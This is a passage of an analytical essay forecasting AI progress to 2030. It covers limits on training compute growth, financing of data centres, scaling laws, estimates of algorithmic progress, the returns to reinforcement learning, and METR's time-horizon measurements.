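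The delay between chips has probably become less of a problem too. The 2024 estimate assumed servers of eight chips, with slower links between servers, and Epoch AI suggested larger groups of chips as one remedy. Nvidia now sells racks that connect 72 chips directly. Distance between sites shouldn't matter much either. Epoch AI calculated that data centres around an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre could synchronise every 110 milliseconds, or about 240 million times in 300 days, which would allow training runs of about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

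Data is the one limit that may have tightened. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, which saves compute but requires more data. In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, estimated that the best ratio for a very sparse model might be 240 tokens for each parameter in use, rather than 20. At that ratio, a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 2,800 trillion tokens, more than five times the text on the indexed web. Developers can repeat good text about five times with little loss, but they discard most web text because its quality is poor. Recent models whose developers disclose the figure were trained on only 36 to 40 trillion tokens.

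Developers will probably run short of human-written text before 2030. Training compute can still grow, because companies can use it to generate data. In mathematics and programming, a model can generate many attempts at a problem, and a program can pick out the correct ones for training. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that generating data this way might take about as much compute as the training itself, doubling the total. In 2025 it argued that training models to reason would let compute keep growing with much less new human data. This is plausible where a computer can check the answers, but less certain for work such as writing a business plan, where quality is harder to check.

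### Users compete for the same chips

Epoch AI assumed in its power estimate that the leading company would put 80% of its capacity into one training run. Companies now use far more than 20% for other things, and Astra's training probably needed less than a sixth of OpenAI's chips. If the leading company gave a single run only a sixth of its power, the run would have about 1.7 GW instead of 8 GW, and the ceiling would fall to roughly 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The size of the largest training run could therefore depend as much on how companies divide their chips as on how many they can get.

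Growing demand from users competes with training for computing power. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how many tokens the world's newest Nvidia chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a strong openly available model. They could produce 20 billion output tokens a second with requests of 8,000 input tokens, but only 500 million with requests of 128,000, as in long programming tasks, because the chips have to store and reread more text. Epoch AI found that this capacity was growing about 3.4 times a year, while the number of tokens that Google and other providers processed was growing about tenfold.

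The comparison is rough, since nobody outside the companies knows how much of the growth comes from small, cheap models. But there were signs of a shortage by April, when *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic's servers couldn't keep up with demand, which left paying customers with usage limits and outages.

A shortage of computing power may delay the next big training run but still make a larger one affordable later. Customers who can't get enough AI will pay more for it, and AI companies can use that money to buy more chips.

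### Money as a fifth limit

*AI in 2030* put the cost of the chips and data centres for an on-trend 2030 training run at about $200 billion. Epoch AI fitted trends to the accounts, from 2023 to early 2026, of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, the *hyperscalers* that build most of the data centres. Their capital spending was growing about 70% a year and their cash from operations about 23%. On those trends, capital spending would overtake cash from operations around the third quarter of 2026.

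By the end of October, *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that the biggest technology companies could no longer cover their spending from operations. Free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was about −$33.5 billion at Amazon, −$9.1 billion at Alphabet and −$2.1 billion at Meta in the third quarter, according to a Chinese news report, *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026). Epoch AI's trends had implied that Alphabet's would turn negative in early 2027 and Meta's later that year. A $5.2 billion European Union fine explains only part of Alphabet's figure. Microsoft still had free cash flow of $18.6 billion.

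None of this has stopped the spending so far. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion in the quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, as Fitzgerald calculated in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Microsoft did cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion, but it did so because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

Companies are filling the gap by borrowing. The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025 and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank puts their potential exposure at just over $4 trillion when it adds leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, as EconoTimes reported in *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure*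 (2026). The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), from November, calls the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one area has become more likely to spread to others.

Anthropic's borrowing illustrates both how much money is available and why the Bank worries. The company announced a $50 billion build-out in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt that lenders then provided for it. Of this, $34.5 billion is for Google's AI chips, which a separate company buys and leases to Anthropic. Broadcom, which profits from sales of those chips, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders charged 5.75% on the largest part of the Broadcom-backed debt and 8.5% on the $4.5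 billion that Broadcom didn't back.

Epoch AI concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. That seems right for the next year or two, since lenders took some of the risk on Anthropic even without a guarantee. But under the arrangement, if Anthropic's revenue collapsed, Broadcom would lose a customer and have to pay that customer's debts at the same time.

Revenue eventually has to cover this spending. Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* cites a calculation by David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia that AI would need to earn $600 billion a year to justify the spending, when it was earning $50 to 100 billion. Spending has since risen. If it levelled off at $1.2 trillion a year, companies would eventually spend that whole amount replacing worn-out or outdated equipment, and would have to earn at least that much on top of their running costs. Part of the equipment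 serves ordinary cloud computing, so this overstates what AI itself must earn.

The sum is very large for one industry but small next to the world's wages, which Epoch AI estimates at about $60 trillion a year. AI that did work worth 2% of those wages could cover it. The argument's first premise, that computing power will keep growing, therefore depends partly on its third, that better models do valuable work. If customers are disappointed with AI, the money for larger models will run out.

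### Votes against data centres

On 3 November 2026, US voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, by CNBC's count. They sided against data centres on nearly every measure, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

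Local votes against data centers mostly push projects elsewhere, because developers can choose among thousands of American towns or build abroad. One of the largest sites on Epoch AI's list, with 2 million H100 equivalents planned for 2028, is in the United Arab Emirates. Still, a company that loses a site may also lose its grid connection, which can take years to replace. State or national restrictions would slow the growth in computing power far more than local votes.

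### Longer waits between investments

A company that doubles its computing power every year has to start each project before it knows how well the last one paid off. Epoch AI argued in a 2025 essay that this will slow growth, because larger projects take longer to build.

| Compute investment by one lab | What the lab has to do | Wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
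| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 to 30 billion | Build a very large data centre or a power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Have a chip factory upgraded | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Have a new chip factory built | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to the wait before new models earn money. The essay assumes that investors will pay for one step at a time, waiting until the new models are earning money before deciding on the next, because the returns are too uncertain to justify a thousandfold increase at once. If the wait grows from six months to three years, so does the time between steps. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that amount was growing 2.2 times a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expected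 the longer waits to delay this until around 2035. Training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two by using a larger share of the company's chips.

Events since then have mostly gone against the essay. OpenAI roughly tripled its compute budget in 2026. Investors also committed money to Anthropic well before they could see the returns. Epoch AI (2025) found that companies can build gigawatt-scale data centres in two years or less. The essay cited Hyperion as a slow project, due in late 2029 or 2030, whereas Epoch AI's 2026 list shows it reaching 3.7 million H100 equivalents by January 2028. But the longest wait in the table, for new chip factories, is still to come, and money can't shorten it much.

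### Nesov's slowdown

Nesov thought that spending on the largest training systems could not keep growing at the same rate until 2030 unless AI had by then become a transformative commercial success. He compared the chips OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2022 with those due at its site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026, and found that the computing power of the largest systems was growing by a factor of about 3.55 a year. Better chips accounted for a factor of about 1.4, and the rest came from spending. The cost of a system was rising by a factor of 2.35 a year, from $4 to 5 billion in 2024 to $22 to 28 billion in 2026. The same trend gives $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov thought was just about possible, and $770 billion in 2030.

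Once spending stops rising, training compute can grow only as fast as chips improve. At 3.55 times a year, compute grows tenfold in about 22 months, while at 1.4 times a year it takes almost seven years. Nesov estimates that training compute would grow 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, and that the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

If growth ran at 3.5 times a year until the end of 2028 and then fell to 1.4 times a year, the largest training run in 2030 would use about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a sixth of what Epoch AI thought feasible. Stock analysts forecast a similar slowdown, but starting earlier. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows consensus forecasts of capital spending rising from $777 billion in 2026 to $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion until 2030. However, analysts have a poor record of forecasting this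 spending. Their consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July (The Next Web, 2026).

One commenter on Nesov's post estimated growth from the supply of chips instead of the budget. The commenter argued that if spending stops growing, chipmakers will have to cut their profit margins, and factories will keep expanding. The commenter guessed that chip production would grow by a factor of 1.3 a year and chip performance by 1.2, for a total of 1.56. That is still a severe slowdown, to about a third of the earlier pace rather than a quarter. Nesov answered that lower margins would help only once and would save about three of the 22 years.

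A company could also delay the slowdown by giving training a larger share of its chips. Raising that share from a sixth to 80% would allow a training run about five times as large, equal to a little over a year of growth at the present pace. The company could do this only once, and its customers would get noticeably worse service.

The best reply is that Nesov's slowdown depends on AI not earning enough, a condition he made explicit. AI companies' revenue has grown quickly since he wrote, but it would have to keep growing at an extraordinary rate to avoid the slowdown. If the largest system cost $200 billion in 2030 and that cost kept rising 2.35 times a year, it would reach about $6 trillion in 2034, roughly a fifth of today's US GDP. Unless AI has made the economy much larger by then, growth in training compute has to slow in the early 2030s, if it hasn't already.

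### Why so much depends on this decade

Many forecasters treat the compute needed for transformative AI as unknown and estimate when the largest training runs will reach it. In these forecasts, the chance that transformative AI arrives in a given year depends on how many orders of magnitude of compute companies add to the largest training runs that year.

Suppose a forecaster thinks the requirement is equally likely to lie in any of the ten orders of magnitude above 10²⁷ FLOP (an invented range). Going from Astra to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030 covers about 2.3 of them, so the forecaster should put the chance of reaching the requirement in those four years at roughly 23%, or more than 5 percentage points a year. If growth then slows to a factor of 1.4 a year, each year covers only 0.15 of an order of magnitude and adds about 1.5 points. Adding another 23 points would take until about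 2046.

Better training methods make the contrast smaller, because they reduce the compute that a given ability requires and could keep improving after 2030. But researchers need compute to test new methods, so this progress would probably slow too. Another commenter on Nesov's post guessed that if companies stopped adding compute and staff, the rate of improvement in methods would halve after two or three years. If so, a slowdown in compute growth around 2029 might not become obvious in the models until 2031 or 2032.

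## How computing power turns into better models

The argument's second premise is that more computing power gives better models. The relationship between compute and a model's skill at predicting text is regular enough to write as a formula. With the formula's first published constants, ten times the compute removes about 30% of the error that training can remove. Better methods add to this, by a factor that researchers estimate at about 1.6 to 10 a year. Since late 2024, much of the improvement has come from reinforcement learning and from letting models reason for longer, and the returns to those are harder to measure.

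### The scaling law

At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A / Nᵃ + B / Dᵇ

*L* is the model's *loss*, its average error at predicting the next token. If the model gave the correct token a probability *p*, its error on that token is −ln *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is near 1 and grows as *p* falls. *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *A*, *B*, *a* and *b* are fitted constants.

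*E* is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because nobody can be sure which word follows "I went to the". The second term is the extra error from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra error from its limited training. These last two add up to the *reducible error*.

Training takes about 6*ND* operations, so on a fixed budget a 1% larger model has to make do with about 1% less text. At the best split between size and text, such a swap neither helps nor hurts, which requires *a* × *A*/*N*ᵃ = *b* × *B*/*D*ᵇ. The two terms then keep the same ratio as the budget grows, so both shrink at the same rate. Solving for *N* and *D* gives, for compute *C*:

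reducible error ∝ C^(−ab / (a + b))

The published exponents were *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28, so the power is −0.154. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.154) ≈ 0.70, a cut of about 30%. The company would use the added compute to train a model 2.8 times as large on 3.5 times as much text.

OpenAI researchers had earlier advised putting most of any increase in computing power into model size. DeepMind tested the new advice by training Chinchilla on the same compute budget as its older model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, while Gopher had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, and scored more than 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a large set of exam questions.

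The constants needed correcting, though. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the exponents for publication had added to the error. The published constants implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20. The new constants (*a* = 0.348, *b* = 0.366, *E* = 1.82) imply a best ratio of about 20, and that each tenfold increase in compute cuts reducible error by 34%. The next table applies them to four training budgets.

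| Training compute (FLOP) | Best model size | Training tokens | Reducible error | Total error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²² | 9 billion | 180 billion | 0.32 | 2.14 |
| 10²⁴ | 96 billion | 1.7 trillion | 0.14 | 1.96 |
| 10²⁶ | 1 trillion | 16 trillion | 0.06 | 1.88 |
| 10²⁸ | 11 trillion | 155 trillion | 0.03 | 1.84 |

The lower rows are extrapolations far beyond the models used for the fit. Companies also no longer follow the 20-to-1 rule. It gives the lowest error for a given training budget, but smaller models are cheaper to run, so developers train small models on far more text than the rule suggests, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

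### Why steady gains need exponential growth

Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same share of the remaining reducible error, so each step takes ten times as much compute as the last and removes less error. With the published exponents, halving the reducible error takes about 90 times the compute. That would take under three years if compute grew fivefold a year, about four years at threefold, and 13 years at 1.4-fold, the rate Nesov expects once spending stops rising.

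Adding a fixed amount of compute each year would be much slower still. A company that started with one unit and added one more every year would need nine years for its first tenfold increase and another ninety for its second. Despite diminishing returns, progress can therefore stay steady, but only if something grows exponentially, whether compute, data or the quality of the methods.

### Low error is not ability

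Forecasters care about what models can do, but the scaling law predicts only a model's average error on text. Most tokens are easy to predict or unimportant. A wrong digit in a calculation can ruin the answer, but it may add no more to the average than an unexpected synonym. In the table, a hundredfold increase from 10²⁶ FLOP lowers the total error by only 2%, and the formula doesn't show which abilities that 2% would bring.

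A model's abilities can jump in ways that its error doesn't predict. When researchers released MATH, a set of competition problems, in 2021, the best models solved about 5% of them, and its creators thought it would be impractical to do well just by making models bigger. A year later the best score was 50%. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, describes this in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024).

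He also gives an example in which ability improved while the underlying text predictor stayed the same. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested versions of GPT-4 on tasks that require many steps. The base model, which had only learned to predict text, completed 5% of them. The version OpenAI released completed 20%, and better follow-up training, tools and supporting software raised this to nearly 40%.

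Models with lower error have repeatedly been more capable, which is good evidence that the link is real. But forecasters have to test models separately on tasks to measure how much their ability improves.

### Effective compute

Researchers often combine compute and better methods into one measure, *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. If a new method matches the performance of the reference year's methods with a tenth of the operations, a 10²⁵ FLOP training run using the new method counts as 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute.

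Aschenbrenner used this accounting to forecast AGI by 2027. He estimated that compute grew by 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and that better algorithms added the equivalent of another 1 to 2. By his comparison, these gains took models from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student in four years. He expected compute and algorithms each to keep improving by about half an order of magnitude a year. His best guess was that together they would add another 5 orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, enough for a second jump of the same size.

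To this he added "unhobbling", meaning changes that let a model use abilities it already has. Examples include letting it reason in writing before it answers and giving it a web browser. He didn't convert these changes into effective compute, though he thought they mattered about as much as the rest.

The compute half of this forecast has held up well so far. GPT-6 Astra used 47 times as much training compute as GPT-4. That is an increase of 1.7 orders of magnitude in three and a half years, close to the 1.75 predicted by a rate of half an order a year. But the argument depends much more on the comparison between models and schoolchildren, which is only an analogy and not a reason to expect equal steps in effective compute to bring equal steps in ability.

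Google DeepMind researchers made a similar calculation two years later. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, multiplied three yearly factors:

1.5 (better hardware) × 2.5 (more spending) × 3 (better algorithms) = 11.25

They rounded this down to 10 times a year, or a thousandfold by the end of the decade. Unlike Aschenbrenner, they left open how much this growth would improve models' abilities. Ability would improve exponentially if it rises in proportion to effective compute, but only linearly if each equal gain requires a tenfold increase in effective compute.

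Multiplying the factors assumes that each would continue to grow without the others. This is roughly right for hardware and spending, but for algorithms it depends on where the progress comes from.

### Measuring better methods

The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to fix a level of performance and see how much less compute later methods need to reach it. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019, researchers could match its performance with 44 times less compute, an efficiency gain of about 1.7 times a year. Hernandez and Brown thought this might greatly understate progress because it leaves out the work of making new abilities possible. Before anyone knows how to build a system for a task, doing it by brute force can take an enormous amount of compute.

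In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text. They adjusted Hoffmann's formula so that each parameter and token counted for more every year, as if later models were larger and trained on more text than they really were. The best-fitting rate implied that the compute needed for a given error halves every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), an efficiency gain of about 2.7 times a year.

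Ho and colleagues combined the ten best versions of their statistical fit, which gave a slightly faster rate, and estimated a total gain of about 22,000 times between 2014 and 2023. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, and they attributed 60 to 95% of the improvement in performance to compute. No pair of models in the data showed a gain of even 10,000 times, so the total comes from extending the yearly rate.

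### Compute and methods grew together

Such fits can't easily separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute, because later models nearly always had both. Suppose, for example, that the reducible error halves while compute grows a hundredfold. If error falls with compute to the power −0.15, the extra compute explains the whole improvement. If the power is −0.10, the same improvement needs about 1,000 times the effective compute, so better methods must have contributed the remaining factor of 10.

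That range is realistic. The published exponents give 0.154 and the corrected ones 0.178, while *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.093, measured with different text and a different way of dividing it into tokens.

Comparing large and small models from the same year should help, but the estimates can still be biased. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that developers choose how much compute to use partly according to how good their methods are, which outsiders can't see. If developers with better methods also train larger models, the fit attributes some of the methods' effect to compute and underestimates algorithmic progress. If they use their better methods to save compute, the fit overestimates algorithmic progress.

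Anson Ho, who led the 2024 work, has called this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), he accepts that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than his estimate.

### Gains that appear only at scale

Experiments avoid much of this problem because researchers can train old and new methods with the same compute. Gundlach and colleagues did this with small models of up to 29 million parameters. They compared a modern transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with an older transformer and an LSTM, the leading design before transformers appeared in 2017.

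Most individual improvements made training less than twice as efficient. At a small scale, all the tested changes together made it 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times expected from multiplying their separate effects. Even with generous allowances for untested changes, the total gain stayed under 100 times, far below 22,000.

However, the gap between transformers and LSTMs widened as the models improved. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach one level of error, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extending these curves to a typical 2023 training run gives a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times since 2012, or 2.1 times a year. The move from LSTMs to transformers and Hoffmann's better split of compute between model size and training text make up 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Changes that work equally well at every scale contributed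 only a factor of 2.6 in eleven years, or about 9% a year.

Measured algorithmic progress therefore depends partly on the baseline and on growth in compute. Developers who kept training larger versions of the same transformer would seem to make rapid progress compared with an LSTM, because the gap grows with compute, but no progress compared with last year's transformer. If compute stops growing, much of the measured algorithmic progress stops too, so multiplying a slower compute trend by an unchanged factor of three would overstate future progress.

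The main weakness is the extrapolation. Ho notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, about five orders of magnitude below the scale the conclusion applies to. Over that range, a small error in a slope becomes a large error in the estimate. Gundlach and colleagues also say that more careful tuning might have made the LSTMs scale better.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises a different objection. Researchers may have found methods that suit large scales *because* their employers kept buying more compute. With a fixed supply of compute, they might have looked for, and found, methods that use it more efficiently. Past data can't settle this, since there has been no long period in which AI research continued without growth in compute.

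Better data may matter more than better designs or scale. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of seven yearly design recipes and seven collections of text, from 2019 to 2025, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and the newest design cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it by a factor of about 15, or 1.57 per year. Patel and Han warn that large models may gain less from careful filtering because they have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too.

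| Estimate | Gain a year | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7 times | Image classifiers, 2012 to 2019 |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.7 times | Statistical fit to language models, 2012 to 2023 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 times | Small experiments, extended to 2023 scale |
| Patel and Han | 1.6 times | Small experiments on designs and text, 2019 to 2025 |
| Ho, best guess in 2026 | 10 times | Judgment, including gains after the text-prediction stage |

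Ho's 80% interval around the last figure runs from 2 to 50 times a year. The figure is so much higher partly because it includes recent advances in reasoning, and partly because other fits to newer models gave 6 to 20 times a year. Some of the difference comes from how compute is counted. A developer can use very little compute to train a small model to imitate a large one, but the small model's compute figure leaves out the compute used for the large one.

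About threefold a year seems a reasonable figure for learning from text while compute keeps growing quickly, but it is a poor guide to periods when compute grows slowly.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Scaling up *pre-training*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, no longer explains most of the recent progress. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* argues that this scaling stalled and that since late 2024 companies have turned to reinforcement learning instead. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

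The new approach needs compute during reinforcement learning and each time someone uses the model, because the model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The training teaches the model to make good use of a longer chain, so compute used in training makes the compute used for answering more effective.

Toby Ord, a philosopher, compared the returns to each in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), using charts that OpenAI had published for its first reasoning models, o1 and o3. The scores are for AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students:

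- With 100 times the inference compute, o1's score rose from about 20% to 80%.
- With 100 times the reinforcement learning compute, it rose only from about 33% to 66%.

The second slope is about half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would take twice as many orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times the compute. The o3 chart shows roughly the same trend, with a rise from 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude. One likely reason for the shallower slope is that a model learning to predict text gets feedback on every token, whereas a model solving a problem may write thousands of tokens and learn only whether the answer was right.

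Ord then estimated how much more reinforcement learning compute it would take to match one step in the GPT series, such as GPT-3 to GPT-4. Each step used about 100 times more pre-training compute. Earlier research suggested that 1,000 times the inference compute gives a similar boost. Ord doubled the orders of magnitude for reinforcement learning, which gives 1,000,000 times the compute.

Despite these poor returns, scaling up reinforcement learning was worthwhile at first because companies were using so little compute for it. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises total training compute only from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training amount. But xAI's launch chart for Grok 4, in July 2025, suggested that the model's reinforcement learning had used as much compute as its pre-training. From there, another tenfold increase raises the total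 from 2 to 11 times the pre-training amount, a 5.5-fold increase. Ord concluded that cheap gains from reinforcement learning were nearly over, and that further progress would rely on longer reasoning, which companies have to pay for every time someone uses the model.

### Replies to Ord

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that longer reasoning is often cheaper than reinforcement learning for solving problems already within a model's reach. But reinforcement learning can also let a model solve some problems that it otherwise couldn't, however long it reasoned, so comparing the two on a single test understates what the training adds.

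Epoch AI also doubts the slope. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts, and each curve had only a few points. Better training recipes can make the slope steeper. In experiments from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri et al., 2025), each tenfold increase in compute improved performance more than twice as much with one recipe as with GRPO, a common method. Doubling the slope would halve the orders of magnitude of compute needed for the same gain, so Ord's 10,000 would become 100 and his million would become 1,000. However, the experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3, and OpenAI's own recipe may already have been better than GRPO.

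The figure of a million also depends heavily on how much inference compute it takes to replace training compute. Ord assumes that 1.5 orders of magnitude of inference can replace one of training, and one of his sources is a 2021 study of the board game Hex. Aschenbrenner reads the same study as showing a ratio of 1.2, which would lower the million to about 63,000 even if the slope stays the same. Ord's point about cost is much more reliable, since it follows from simple arithmetic once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training.

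### Newer scaling laws for reinforcement learning

Researchers have begun to fit scaling laws to reinforcement learning as well. Khatri and colleagues propose an S-shaped curve:

score = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (midpoint / compute)^steepness)

As compute increases, the score rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off at a ceiling. Curves fitted to the early part of a training run closely matched its final results. Some methods that looked better at small scale came out worse once the researchers extended the curves to larger amounts of compute.

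Other researchers use a straight line, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, with no ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026) compared the two and found that both fitted the data almost perfectly. Both also predicted results at up to twice the compute, well in mathematics but less reliably in programming and planning.

A test at twice the compute can hardly show whether scores follow a straight line or an S-curve. Suppose a model's score rose from 40% to 50% with the last tenfold increase in compute (the numbers are invented). At twice the compute, a straight line predicts 53% and an S-curve with a ceiling of 60% predicts 52%. At 100 times the compute, the predictions are 70% and 58%. Forecasts for 2030 depend heavily on which curve is right, and the published experiments are too small to show which it is.

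*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), also from October, looked at reinforcement learning outside language modelling. It found that the best model size, batch size and learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters) follow power laws in compute. Developers could use these power laws to choose settings for a large run from the results of small runs, as they do in pre-training, and waste less compute on trial and error.

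AI can keep improving after models reach the ceiling on one test, because developers can move on to harder problems and new kinds of work. In October 2026, a year after Ord's warning, Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks was still rising on trend. The index can't show how much of the rise came from reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, better data or larger models.

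Longer reasoning may not stay expensive either. The same newsletter reports that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year over the past three years. In an example from Epoch AI that assumes a more cautious tenfold fall each year, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after. Costs may fall more slowly for real work than for benchmarks, because small models that imitate larger ones tend to do unusually well on benchmarks and fail more easily elsewhere.

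## Whether better models do longer and more useful work

The argument's third premise is that better models do economically valuable work. On software tasks that a computer can check, the best models now succeed about half the time at jobs that take a skilled person a working week. The length of job that models can do at that success rate has been doubling every three to four months. In mathematics, AI has solved problems that people had failed to solve for more than a century. The evidence from ordinary work is weaker, and much of it comes from models that are now out of date.

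### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes with a stated probability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation measures it:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score.
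2. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For some tasks METR has no reliable times and uses an expert's estimate.
3. Each model attempts every task six times, using software tools. Reviewers then look for runs in which the model cheated.
4. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the chance of success for each task length. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

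For a task of length *t* and a model with 50% horizon *h*, the curve can be written as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵏ)

The constant *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A value of 0.86 puts the 80% horizon at a fifth of the 50% horizon, roughly the ratio METR has found. A model with a two-hour 50% horizon would then have a 36% chance of completing a four-hour task and an 80% chance of completing a 24-minute one.

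The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the model works on it. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR warns that the people it times are new to each task, so a two-hour horizon refers to work that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knew the project would need less time.

### How fast horizons have grown

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They already suspected that growth had sped up in 2024.

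METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) added 73 tasks to METR's set, dropped 15 and changed 53. This brought the total from 170 to 228 and the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The doubling time for models' time horizons since 2019 stayed at seven months, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 (95% interval 107 to 161). Counting only models since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. The more recent doubling times fell because older models scored worse on the new tasks and newer ones scored better. GPT-5's horizon, for example, rose by 55%.

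| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The last figure comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra now works at METR and says she doesn't take the specific number literally. The interval is so wide because Opus 4.6 could do nearly every task in the set, leaving few hard enough to show the limit of its ability. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. Since May 2026, it has warned that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable.

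In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper limit on the model's ability. METR judged the model to be roughly on trend.

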